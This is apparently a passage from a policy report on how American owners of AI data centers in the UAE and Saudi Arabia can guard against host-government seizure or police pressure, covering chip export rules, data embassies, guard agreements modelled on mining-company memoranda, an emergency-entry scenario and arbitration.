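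The host may gain most from the machines by returning them in exchange for payment. Mali returned both the gold and the mine, and received $437 million. If a site serves customers across a region, its owner loses money and reputation every day it is offline, so the owner might pay a lot to end the dispute quickly, whether or not the host could run the machines well.

### What the owner and its government can withhold

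The owner's side has one strong form of leverage, the supply of new chips. In Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that the United States controls key parts of the AI supply chain and could restrict or withdraw export licenses. Winter-Levy expects the Gulf states to depend on foreign technology for the foreseeable future.

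The threat of ending chip deliveries deters seizure less as chips accumulate in the host country, because the host has more to gain and about the same amount to lose. Suppose the UAE receives the planned 500,000 chips a year and each chip stays useful for four years. If it seized the chips after the first year, it would gain at most 500,000 and forfeit the 2 million it would have received over the next four years. After four years of deliveries, it would gain up to 2 million chips, many of them aging, and still forfeit 2 million in future deliveries. A host would also have less to lose if deliveries were about to end anyway, or if Washington had already cut them off over another dispute.

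China is the main uncertainty. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued in 2025 that it could not offer the Gulf a good substitute. But according to a 2026 Middle East Institute paper, the Gulf states could still pursue their AI ambitions without Washington by working with Beijing, though this would take longer and be more complicated. An American threat to stop deliveries will weaken as Chinese chips improve.

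Defense ties give a host another reason not to seize a site. The UAE and Saudi Arabia use American-made Patriot and THAAD missile defense systems, and after the Iranian attacks of 2026 neither can easily risk losing its supply of interceptors in a dispute over a data center.

But defense ties also restrain the United States, which needs its Gulf bases. The United States depended on Turkey's Incirlik base for its air campaign, and it responded to a six-day power cut there with close coordination and careful language. Washington might react similarly if police in Abu Dhabi kept an American company's technicians waiting at the gate for a week. The leverage that defense ties provide belongs to the US government, which may have more important things to ask of the host at the time.

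The company has some leverage. It can stop software support, withdraw its engineers and make its next investment elsewhere. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out that it may also have a direct claim against the host under an investment treaty, but such a claim takes years. Customers inside the host country may be more useful allies. Abu Dhabi's government is putting public services on a cloud system built with Microsoft, under a $3.54 billion agreement. Residents renew licenses and use healthcare services through an AI platform that uses American technology. Shutting out American engineers could disrupt those services.

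### How likely a seizure is in the Gulf

In the most direct warning about these sites, Winter-Levy told Arab News in September 2025 that the Gulf states have leverage too, and could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even "try to seize control of the chips." Winter-Levy was discussing how they might respond if the United States restricted export licenses, and did not say that either government has such a plan.

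The opposing view is that each side needs the other too much for the host to seize a site. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes an "asymmetric interdependence" in which the United States relies on the Gulf to expand its AI capacity quickly, while the Gulf states rely on American technology to diversify their economies. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) argues that chip and cloud deals bind partners to one country's technology and lock out that country's rivals. Neither article is specifically about seizure, but they fairly clearly imply that a government that has staked its economic future on becoming a trusted AI center would ruin that plan by taking the first large site.

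The precedents mostly support this second view on outright seizure. Niger nationalized the mine after its relations with France had broken down and it had ended their military agreements. Russia kept the aircraft after sanctions had cut off its access to new ones. Both had little left to lose from the owner's side. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have much more to lose, because they are still awaiting large chip deliveries and urgently need American air defenses. An unprovoked seizure in either country is therefore unlikely for now.

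Mutual dependence gives much less protection against milder pressure. Turkey was a NATO ally when it cut the power at Incirlik, and Mali put pressure on Barrick while still wanting the company to run its mine. A host that depends on the owner has good reason not to drive it away, but the owner also depends on the host and may give in to a small demand rather than risk the whole relationship. Slow visas before a contract renewal, or a week of trouble at the gate, would do little to endanger the UAE's chip supply. An owner in the Gulf should treat this kind of pressure as likely and prepare for it with spare parts on site, as much stored fuel as it can afford, and enough capacity elsewhere to keep its most important customers running.

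A war could quickly give a host reason to take over a data center for emergency use, even if it felt no hostility toward the owner. The host might promise to pay and to leave when the fighting stopped. Because its forces would already be guarding the site, it could probably act within the hour, and the owner would have to decide almost at once whether to cooperate, withhold its keys or shut the machines down. AI sites in the Gulf have already come under attack, so the owner should settle that decision in advance with its own government and the host's.

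## What governments have agreed in the US-Gulf deals

The US-Gulf AI deals are mainly about keeping American chips and computing power away from China. The published terms don't cover who may guard a site, when host-state forces may enter it, or what the United States would do if the host took it over, so they are little help to an owner who wants both governments to settle these questions in advance. Some unpublished terms probably deal with physical security, but an owner who hasn't seen them can't rely on them.

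The table shows the five main instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Status | Is the text public? | Guards and physical access | US inspection | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-G42 assurances (2024) | Apparently in force | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Never enforced; mostly rescinded in November 2026 | Yes | Physical security controls for approved data centers | Audits of approved data centers | No known provision |
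| US-UAE framework (May 2025) | In force | In outline | Broad security commitments | Expected but unconfirmed | No public term |
| G42 and Humain licenses (November 2025) | G42 no longer needs one for new chips; Humain does | No | Unpublished security conditions | Commerce monitors compliance; details unpublished | Unknown |
| UAE export rule (July 2026) | In force | Yes | Easier export of security equipment; nothing on guards | Nothing | Nothing |

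### Microsoft's agreement with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, this is a contract between the companies, which they negotiated with input from the US and UAE governments, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The agreement's text has not been published.

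Public reports describe some of the terms. G42 must follow US export controls, check who its customers are and exclude Chinese entities. A joint compliance committee is supposed to meet every quarter. Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in UAE courts. Microsoft has also said it considered a "vault within a vault", which would separate the advanced chips and model weights from the rest of G42's building both physically and in software. This would keep G42's guards away from the servers, but there is no public confirmation that Microsoft built it.

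The agreement binds G42 but not the UAE government. If G42's gate staff carelessly let in an intruder, Microsoft might have a claim against G42. If police officers ordered the staff to step aside, G42 could argue that it had to obey the law, and the police have made Microsoft no promises. A London tribunal might eventually award Microsoft money, but it couldn't quickly get the company's engineers back into the building.

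The agreement also appears to cover only the cloud systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centers. In September 2024 the US government approved advanced chips for one such facility, with restrictions on who could use them. Chavez found no similar agreement for Stargate UAE, so OpenAI and Oracle shouldn't assume they have Microsoft's protections.

### Security rules that never reached the Gulf

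The US government has twice tried to set general security standards for overseas data centers. The first attempt was *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It let trusted data centers get approval in advance instead of a separate license for each shipment. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported at the time that Washington might also require on-site reviews and security commitments from the host government. Such a commitment could have limited what police may do inside a site. But Chavez found that no Gulf operator appeared to have received advance approval by October 2025.

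The second attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, it would have set quotas on computing power for most countries and required data centers seeking approval to have significant physical and cyber security controls. The baseline security requirements were due to take effect on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

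In May 2025, eight months before those duties were due, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator that still wants advance approval under the 2024 program should ask BIS which security duties still apply.

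### The 2025 framework and the first licenses

The May 2025 framework between the United States and the UAE is an agreement between governments, unlike Microsoft's contract. During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the UAE committed in general terms to security protocols compatible with American ones, especially those against the diversion of US technology. The two sides left the detailed conditions and their enforcement for later.

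Of the 500,000 chips a year in the preliminary plan, 100,000 would go to G42 and 400,000 to American companies operating in the UAE. Chavez expected the export licenses to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require activity logs, and give the United States a right to inspect. Inspectors could have checked for missing chips but not for copied model weights. They would also have needed Emirati visas and access to the site, so the inspections would have depended on the UAE's cooperation.

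In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced the first large licenses for the Gulf companies G42 and Humain, allowing each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Commerce said it would monitor compliance but did not list the requirements. In January 2026 a memo from the Middle East Institute urged Commerce to publish them, including any rules on physical site security, so that other companies would know what to build.

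The conditions probably covered physical security. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), some UAE companies operating under earlier authorizations developed compliance systems to meet enhanced American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. The physical security requirements could range from a stronger fence to a rule on who may enter the server room. A tenant in a G42 building should ask to see G42's compliance plan, which may contain more about guards than any government has published.

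The license conditions still matter in Saudi Arabia because the July 2026 rule applies only to the UAE. Humain is expected to run its own data centers without an American operator, but AWS will run the cloud systems in the two companies' joint project. They haven't disclosed who will own or manage that project's buildings.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

On 14 July 2026 the US government published a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, that removed the license requirement for many chip shipments to the UAE, effective 10 July. The rule moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside close US allies. The Commerce Department uses these groups to determine how easily exporters can send sensitive goods to each country. Exporters of advanced AI chips to the UAE still need a license unless the company or agency receiving the chips, and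 everyone who will use them, is on a list of approved recipients.

The rule also opened a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) to some of these recipients. The exception lets exporters ship certain military and other sensitive goods without an individual license if the parties meet conditions such as keeping records.

| Recipient | Advanced AI chips without a license | Other sensitive goods under STA |
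|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| Other companies, including UAE state-owned ones | Only if Commerce adds them to the list | Only if Commerce adds them to the list |

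Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Commerce considers the applicant's compliance record and US security interests, but the rule doesn't specify what an application must include (Latham & Watkins, *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE*, 2026), so applicants can't tell whether they need to describe their guards.

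The approvals cover companies and agencies rather than individual sites. The list has an address column, but the Commerce Department left it blank for G42 and Core42. A new G42 site doesn't seem to need its own US security review before the chips arrive, even if a different Emirati force guards it.

The armed forces' place on the list also affects the risk of seizure. If the UAE government took over an American data center, Washington would find it harder to argue under export law that the chips had reached a forbidden user, because Commerce has already approved that government to receive them. The owner could still object that the state had taken its property, and separate US controls on dangerous uses would still apply. However, a government that can buy American chips freely has less reason to seize them.

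### The April 2027 deadline

The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. Commerce says that if the companies have not become US companies by then, they must apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define "become US companies". The phrase might require a head office in the United States, a majority of American shareholders or something else.

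An American tenant should find out which meaning Commerce intends, because the change could affect who instructs the guards. If G42 had mostly American owners, it might be more willing to let a tenant choose the gate staff, and US authorities could supervise the company more closely. But Sheikh Tahnoun might keep effective control through voting rights or a board seat. UAE law would also still apply to the buildings, and the same police force would operate outside them.

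If G42 misses the deadline, it would need a license to receive new chips. The rule does not require chips that have already arrived to be returned or switched off. American companies on the list could keep importing their own chips. Stargate UAE is more exposed if G42 owns the project's chips, and Chavez says G42 reportedly owns and funds the project. A tenant signing a lease before April should therefore ask who will import replacement chips if the landlord loses its approval.

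### Thermal cameras and other security equipment

Commerce expects the STA exception to help American companies install security equipment at their UAE data centers, such as thermal imaging cameras, which detect people by their body heat. These cameras let a small guard team watch a long fence at night, so an owner can use fewer patrols near the buildings.

The exception requires every end user of the cameras to be on the approved list, and neither G42 nor Core42 has STA approval. An American tenant might therefore need a license to hand its cameras to G42's private guards, but it may not need one to share them with the police, who should qualify as a government agency. An owner can avoid much of this problem by having its own employees run the cameras and send the guards only alarms and directions. Its lawyers should still check whether guards from an outside security company count as users.

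### Whether the rule weakened protection

Commerce justifies the rule mainly by the UAE's value as an ally and trading partner. It cites the country's support in the war against Iran, its status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also says the UAE has an effective system for controlling trade in sensitive goods and that a US export control officer works closely with the local authorities.

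Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) objects that G42 can now buy millions of chips and host frontier models without the security conditions placed on its earlier shipments. It argues that model weights may become harder to protect because the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. It also finds that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, disagrees and has called some commentary on the rule inaccurate, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). Core42 is one of the two Emirati firms that gain most from the rule.

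Just Security has the better argument where G42 runs the site. Commerce trusts the UAE because of its conduct as an ally and its efforts to stop smuggling, but neither determines who can enter a server room. The US government could use license conditions to demand better physical security at an Emirati-owned site, and it has given up that power for new shipments. The conditions remain unpublished, so it is impossible to tell how much protection was lost. G42 has a strong reason to keep its existing controls until at least April, when it may need to ask Commerce for a new approval. It is unclear from the rule whether the old conditions still apply to chips that G42 received under a license, so a tenant should ask.

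The November 2026 rule addressed another of Just Security's objections, that lifting the licenses also removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in the UAE. Before the rule, US export controls did not generally stop foreign data centers from renting computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

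The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure of computing power. An H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The approved UAE recipients presumably have to comply too, since the July rule did not exempt them from controls on particular uses and users. The new control makes a large Chinese customer at a UAE site less likely, but it doesn't restrict the guards.

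The UAE might also lose its new status. The change is purely administrative, so the United States can revise it quickly, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*. If Washington did so in an unrelated dispute, an owner could lose access to new chips while still relying on the angry government's police to guard its site.

### Data embassies

Some Gulf officials have proposed another kind of protection, the data embassy. This is a data center, or part of one, where a foreign country's law applies to the data even though the building is in the host country. Despite the name, the host's police would have to stay outside only if the agreement establishing the data embassy required it.

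The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations gives embassies almost exactly the protection a data center's owner would want, but it does not cover commercial data centers. Under Article 22, the host must protect an embassy from intruders, and its officials, including any police guarding the gate, may not enter without the consent of the head of the mission.

Estonia obtained similar protection under a 2017 agreement for backup copies of important state records, which it keeps in a data center in Luxembourg. Luxembourg officials may not enter Estonia's area of the data center without permission. Bahrain's 2018 cloud law is weaker because it applies a foreign customer's home law to that customer's data in Bahrain but doesn't make the building protected premises.

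Saudi Arabia's telecommunications regulator proposed a Global AI Hub Law in April 2025, with three types of data center:

- A private hub would serve a foreign government, under an agreement between that government and Saudi Arabia.
- An extended hub would have a commercial operator but would also depend on an agreement between the two governments.
- A virtual hub would let an ordinary provider in Saudi Arabia host customers' data under the law of an approved foreign country.

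The proposal was still a draft when public consultation closed in May 2025, and an owner should treat it as a draft unless its lawyers find an enacted version in the official gazette. The UAE has mainly discussed data embassies with individual governments, as in a February 2025 framework with France that mentions "virtual data embassies" in both countries. The UAE appears to have no general law that creates them.

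A virtual hub would be the easiest kind for an American company to use, but it would probably do the least to keep police out. Foreign law might protect a customer's records from a Saudi court order, but the police would keep their ordinary powers over the building, such as closing the gate or entering during a fire. A private or extended hub could offer more protection if the two governments agreed that nobody from the host state may enter without consent. An owner interested in a data embassy should therefore ask the US government to negotiate a clause covering the premises as well as the data. Even that clause would not physically stop a host state determined to enter. Iran had a duty to protect the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, but it endorsed the students who occupied the embassy and held the staff hostage.

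### A Malaysian comparison

Sites outside the Gulf can also lack agreed rules on guards. In the Malaysian state of Johor, the utility company YTL Power has built an AI data center in partnership with Nvidia. As with Humain, a local company owns the site and the technology inside is American. No well-known US-Malaysian agreement specifies who may guard such a building.

Malaysia and the UAE now face different US export rules. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, citing the risk of diversion. Shipments to qualifying US-headquartered companies are exempt, but the exporter must report them. A Malaysian company like YTL would normally need a license for new chips, while G42 doesn't need one before April. The Commerce Department could attach conditions on physical security or inspection to the Malaysian license.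 An American company that owns its chips would usually need no license in either country, so it would have to arrange its own protection from the host.

Malaysia also shows how rules against smuggling can make it harder for a legitimate owner to remove its chips. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips. This helps the United States keep them from China, but an American company leaving Malaysia also needs the host's permission to take its chips along. The UAE's controls on sensitive trade, which the US Commerce Department praises, could have the same effect. Before shipping any chips in, an owner should ask the US and host governments to approve their return.

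### What the Institute for Progress proposes

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed security conditions for a new US program that promotes AI exports. IFP submitted them to Commerce in December 2025 and later updated them. They would apply to groups of companies that export large amounts of computing power with government support:

- The companies would submit plans for physical security, personnel and cybersecurity, which could include monitoring by an outside party.
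- They would keep the hardware at the approved location and record where it is.
- They would promptly tell BIS about changes in the hardware's ownership or signs of diversion.
- BIS could audit the site and ask for its records at any time.

In high-risk countries, IFP would consider stricter measures, including US Defense Department building standards and chips that can report their location. It also prefers American-run cloud services over direct chip sales, because the operator can check its customers and cut off their access.

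These conditions would improve on the July rule. A physical security plan would give Commerce a reason to ask who supplies the guards, and an audit might uncover a landlord's staff entering rooms they shouldn't. Companies would bear some cost, but IFP argues that responsible firms already take the basic measures. The conditions would also leave small exports almost unrestricted.

The promises in these proposals would come from the exporting companies, however, so a host government could still refuse entry to an American auditor or send its police inside. The duty to report changes in ownership might also not cover an occupation that left legal ownership unchanged. Commerce could address part of these weaknesses by requiring a report whenever the operator loses control of a gate, a server room or the camera system. It could also ask the host government to promise in writing to admit US auditors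 and to keep its forces out of the inner perimeter except in defined emergencies.

IFP also mentions political risk insurance from the US International Development Finance Corporation, which can cover expropriation (a government taking the property) and losses from conflict. The agency was set up mainly to support investment in poorer countries, so an owner should check whether it would insure a site in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The owner should also ask whether the policy pays if police block the gate for months but the government doesn't take title. IFP advises against spending much of the export program's limited money in the Gulf, where American companies are already investing heavily, so owners there may have to buy this cover privately.

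## Writing the agreement with the guard force

Neither government has published promises about guards, so the owner has to settle the details with the guard force in a guard agreement, which sets out posts, access, conduct and emergencies in writing. No AI company appears to have published one. The best examples to follow are the memoranda of understanding that oil and mining companies sign with police and armies.

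### What mining companies agree with police

Many of these memoranda follow the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights. The US and British governments, a group of oil and mining companies and several nongovernmental organizations agreed on the principles in December 2000, according to *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*, a guide from MIGA, the World Bank Group's investment guarantee agency. Under the current text, the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights* (2023), companies should seek a force proportionate to the threat and keep officers with a credible record of abuse off the site. The text also notes that a company may have to reimburse the state's costs.

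The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Model Clauses for Agreements Between Government Security Forces and Companies* (2019) puts these aims into contract language. Under these clauses, the force trains and screens its officers before posting them, appoints a liaison, and suspends from the site anyone under investigation. The company pays for no weapons and has no authority to supervise, direct or control the force. This lack of authority helps the company in a lawsuit over police violence, but it means nobody on its staff can order an officer out of a room.

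African Barrick Gold's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2010) for North Mara, a gold mine in Tanzania, is especially useful because its text is public. Under it, police stay outside the mine's security fence unless the company's security manager asks them in. The police give the company a roster with each officer's name and service number, and officers sign in person for their daily allowances. The company can refuse officers who don't meet the agreed standards. The two sides hold monthly minuted meetings, and any dispute that lasts 30 days goes to the head of the national police and the company's chief lawyer.

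These documents are mainly about violence and corruption. They contain almost nothing on phones, camera footage or storage drives, so an owner of AI compute has to write its own clauses on them.

### Whether such agreements change conduct

The evidence is thin and mostly discouraging. *Police Violence at the North Mara Gold Mine* (2022), by the British corporate watchdog RAID, reports that police assigned to the mine had killed at least four people and seriously injured seven since September 2019. Mine security staff and police told RAID that officers were in the security control room and used the company's radio frequency. The 2010 memorandum with the police provided support for up to 32 officers, but RAID estimated in 2022 that 100 to 150 were assigned to the mine.

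Barrick, the mine's majority owner, replied that it doesn't control the police and that outside assessments had found considerable improvement. The 2010 agreement ran only until 2012, so RAID's findings don't prove a breach of the agreement's fence clause, but they suggest how far a force can move into a site over a decade.

*From Compliance to Practice* (Börzel and Hönke 2011) studied two mining companies in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Both had written the principles into their policies, but the police at the mines received no human rights training from them because the state feared foreign influence over its forces and refused outside trainers. One company, Anvil, negotiated permission to brief the national police commander, who would decide what to pass on. At the other company, a police officer investigating a theft asked for $50 and withheld his findings when he didn't get it.

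Under a 2020 memorandum, TotalEnergies' gas project in Mozambique housed and fed about 600 soldiers and paid them bonuses, which they would lose for any involvement in abuse, according to the French broadcaster RFI. The project suspended payments in 2021 over the alleged abuse of two fishermen. But a report commissioned by TotalEnergies doubted that the bonus could deter abuse, warned that the payments made the companies behind the project responsible for violations, and called for the payments to end, according to Zitamar News' *Total publishes landmark report on Cabo Delgado*. World Oil's *TotalEnergies reaffirms stance on security, human rights amid Mozambique allegations* (2025) notes that the memorandum has since expired.

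Vandome and Vines (2021), writing for the think tank Chatham House, are more positive. They report that several companies in Mozambique use the principles to guide their dealings with security forces and to identify risks of abuse. This is stronger evidence that companies have adopted the principles than that soldiers have changed their behavior.

None of this work compares similar sites with and without an agreement, and much of it concerns poorly paid forces in conflict areas, whereas Gulf police are less likely to ask for $50 payments. Congo's refusal of foreign trainers is probably more relevant to the Gulf, because rich governments also dislike companies instructing their police. An owner should therefore favor clauses it can carry out itself, such as checking faces against a roster, over promises that the police will discipline their own officers.

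### Eleven clauses for a data center

The objections and compromises below are judgments, partly based on the mining memoranda.

| Clause | The host's likely objection | Workable compromise | Sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards stay at the outer perimeter | Police must be free to pursue a crime anywhere | They enter buildings at the site manager's request, under a court order or in a listed emergency | Officers are inside and the log has no request |
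| Named officers, rotated on a schedule | Officers' identities are secret | The commander picks them; the owner gets photographs and service numbers and may object | A face at the gate isn't on the roster |
| Escorted entry | An officer can't wait for a civilian | The owner keeps an escort on duty at all hours and promises a maximum wait | An inner door opens without an escort's badge |
| No personal phones or recording devices inside | Commanders must be able to reach their officers | Police radios stay on; phones go into lockers at the inner door | A wireless scan finds an unknown device |
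| The owner keeps camera and badge records | Police need evidence | The owner quickly supplies copies for a stated time and place | Police ask for weeks of footage, or a recording has a gap |
| Emergency entry follows a set procedure | Delay could cost lives | Danger to life removes every condition | Officers stay after the all-clear |
| Minimum force | Only the state can regulate its police | The text cites national law and UN standards, and marks fuel and electrical areas on a map | The owner learns of a shooting from its own staff |
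| Payment to the state, never to officers | The police budget can't cover the post | The owner pays a ministry account at the official rate | Someone asks for cash, or the bill exceeds the roster |
| Notice before a unit changes | Deployments are secret | Three days' notice for planned changes; a call from a known officer for urgent ones | A new unit arrives unannounced |
| Joint fact-finding after incidents | Companies can't investigate police | Each side investigates its own people and shares written findings by a fixed date | A suspended officer reappears |
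| The owner may remove its staff and equipment | Customs or prosecutors may need them | The host approves a list of serial numbers in advance; only a court order can hold a person or item | The gate demands a new document for a listed item |

The perimeter clause needs a map, because one party may take "the perimeter" to mean the fence and the other may take it to mean the building wall. The map should mark the rooms that officers never enter on routine duty, starting with the camera control room. The agreement should also cap the number of officers and name their unit. If it doesn't name the unit, the owner would have little basis to object when a different one arrived. EarthRights International's *Agreements between the National Police and the extractive companies in Peru* (2019) reviewed 138 agreements and found that 64 percent didn't specify the police division and about a quarter gave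 no exact number of officers.

The force could rotate out a third of the gate team every two months, so that no officer stays longer than six months and the site never has an entirely new team.

The phone rule should also apply to the owner's employees, or officers may reasonably take it as an insult. Radios for private guards are harder to arrange in the UAE. Under Article 15 of the country's 2006 law on guard companies, the owner can't give these guards encrypted radios unless the authorities have licensed the devices. The authorities can also inspect a guard company's records at any time, so the owner should keep badge logs and camera footage on its own systems and give the company as few copies as possible.

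The model clauses allow officers to use lethal force only against an imminent threat to human life, or as the laws of war permit. Unless the laws of war apply, an officer may not shoot a thief running away with a storage drive. The owner shouldn't ask for a looser rule, because police violence can bring lawsuits in the owner's home country even if the company never gave an order. Barrick has so far kept one group of North Mara cases out of Canadian courts. In April 2026 an Ontario appeal court held that they belonged in Tanzania, without deciding whether the allegations were true, according to Law Times' *Victims of alleged police violence, killings at Barrick mine must litigate case*.

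Until 2017 most companies in Peru paid police officers directly. They now pay into a state account and the state pays the officers, which gives individual officers less opportunity to bargain and lowers the risk of breaking US law on bribing foreign officials. The company's reputation is still at risk, though. After Barrick agreed in 2009 to bear most of the cost of police squads at its Porgera mine in Papua New Guinea, the arrangement led to serious accusations of abuse, according to Human Rights Watch's *Gold's Costly Dividend*. The owner's lawyers should check that local law lets police sell such services. Peru's Constitutional Tribunal, for example, has set strict criteria that limit these contracts (Kamphuis 2020, *Peru Constitutional Tribunal sets strict criteria for private security contracts*).

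At North Mara, the company could end its support on three working days' notice. That is useful if a payment turns out to be illegal, but it gives the company little leverage over a government. The police can stay after the money stops, and the owner may then have resentful officers at its gate.

### Getting the host to sign

The *Security and Human Rights Toolkit* (2023) from DCAF, a Geneva center on police and military governance, advises companies to base the memorandum on national law and present it as a way to manage expectations. Police may respond better to terms like "operational excellence" than to "human rights." If the host refuses a full agreement, the company can start with smaller ones on specific concerns. A data center owner should begin with emergency entry and the escort rule, because the host can accept both as safety measures without implying that its officers are distrusted.

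The toolkit also recommends agreements at both the national and local levels. An agreement with the ministry has little effect if the guards have never seen the rules, and one with the local commander may lapse when headquarters sends a replacement. The owner should get both signatures and give each shift a one-page summary of the rules in the guards' own language.

A tenant also needs commitments from its landlord. If G42 runs the gate and loading dock at an Abu Dhabi site, for example, an agreement between the American operator and the police does not cover the company that admits people every day. The lease should require the landlord to follow the guard agreement and to tell the tenant about any police request before acting on it, unless a life is in danger.

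### A fire alarm at night

Suppose a smoke detector goes off in a server hall at 2:10 a.m. The site has a police post outside the gate, two private guards, a shift manager and four technicians. The nearest fire station is 12 minutes away. At 2:12 a police sergeant arrives at the gate with six officers, says people may be trapped and demands entry to the hall.

Under a good emergency clause, the next hour would go roughly like this:

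1. **2:12.** The private guards open the outer gate and take the officers to the assembly point outside the building. Keeping them beyond the fence would gain little and look like obstruction.
2. **2:13.** The shift manager checks the badge records against the people at the assembly point and looks at the hall's cameras. All four technicians are outside. The cameras show thin smoke but no flames, and a second detector is silent.
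3. **2:14.** The manager tells the sergeant that nobody is missing. The officers clear the road for the fire engine, and one of them waits with an escort at the inner door.
4. **2:22.** The firefighters arrive and take charge of the building. They go in with an escort, find a burnt-out power supply and disconnect it.
5. **2:50.** The senior firefighter gives the all-clear. Everyone leaves through one door, where the owner's staff check names against the entry list and look inside equipment cases.
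6. **By noon.** Both sides sign a list of who entered, when and why. The owner's staff have counted the drives near the fault, checked the seals on the racks and saved the detector's log outside the country.

But if a technician is missing, or the cameras fail and the manager can't tell whether anyone is inside, the manager immediately opens the hall to anyone able to help, with or without an escort, and nobody collects phones. The owner accepts some risk of espionage so that the police have no reasonable objection to the rule.

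The sergeant might also insist on entering after hearing that everyone is safe, perhaps because a superior has ordered it. The staff shouldn't block armed officers. The manager should object once in writing, ask who gave the order, and call the owner's duty officer abroad, who can shut down the most sensitive machines. An escort should follow the officers if that is safe. The objection won't stop them, but it gives the owner a specific complaint to raise with the ministry in the morning.

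A host could also fake the emergency, since setting off a smoke detector is easy. The owner should be suspicious if officers arrive before the alarm sounds, head for a different hall or ask for the camera room, or if the hall that stores the weights has three false alarms in a month. The owner should rehearse the procedure with the police and fire service twice a year, preferably in an empty hall, because a drill among working servers would show outsiders the layout.

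### What the agreement cannot do

A government can override a guard agreement in an emergency, and its officers will follow a minister's order over the agreement. Hiring private guards doesn't solve this problem. In the UAE, for example, Article 13 of the guard law requires private security companies to coordinate fully with the authorities so that their work doesn't conflict with official security measures.

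The owner can still ask for terms on how the host uses this power. The agreement could require a written order that names the responsible official, gives the reason and sets an end date. It could also give the owner time to shut down the machines safely and require notice to the US embassy. A government that would never promise to stay out might accept these terms, because they leave its authority intact.

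The agreement also gives the owner little control over vetting. The state holds its officers' files and may refuse to share them, and the model clauses leave screening to the force itself. Even an honest background check would miss the officer the owner fears most, one who secretly reports to the host's intelligence service, because that officer is not disloyal to the host. The owner can ask for written confirmation that each officer passed a check on a certain date, but it should put more effort into vetting its own escorts, whom it can dismiss.

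### Investment treaties

The North Mara memorandum refers disputes up each party's hierarchy and does not provide for arbitration. An owner that wants a legal remedy against the host state has to rely on a treaty or write the remedy into a contract.

Among the six Gulf Cooperation Council states, Bahrain has a bilateral investment treaty with the United States, signed in 1999. The US government's Trade Compliance Center says the treaty provides for prompt, adequate and effective compensation for expropriation and lets investors transfer funds freely. Oman's free trade agreement with the United States has an investment chapter with similar protections. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait appear to have no such treaty with the United States, so an American company probably can't bring a treaty claim directly over a site in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. The company's lawyers should check for new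 agreements before it invests.

The company might get treaty protection by investing through a subsidiary in a third country. Bahrain, for example, has a treaty with the UAE that includes a clause on losses from war, armed conflict and states of emergency, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Such clauses often promise only that the host will treat foreign investors no worse than others when it compensates for losses. The company also has to set up the subsidiary early. In 2015 a tribunal threw out Philip Morris's claim against Australia because the company had reorganized to gain treaty protection when the dispute was already foreseeable.

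### Arbitration and sovereign immunity

A contract can provide for arbitration without any investment treaty. The UAE and Saudi Arabia belong to the 1958 New York Convention, under which courts in member countries enforce foreign arbitration awards. Covington warns, however, that the reliability of local enforcement varies. Investors often choose the Abu Dhabi Global Market or the Dubai International Financial Centre as the legal seat because these zones have their own courts and use English common law. A seat in London or Singapore would put the tribunal further from the host government's influence.

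A state can usually claim immunity from lawsuits and from the seizure of its property. The owner therefore needs two waivers, one covering the proceedings and one covering enforcement of the arbitration award. Even with both, courts rarely let a creditor take embassies or military equipment, so the owner should find out which commercial assets the state holds abroad. The official who signs must also have the authority to sign. Under Saudi Arabia's 2012 arbitration law, government bodies need the prime minister's approval to agree to arbitration unless another law allows it.

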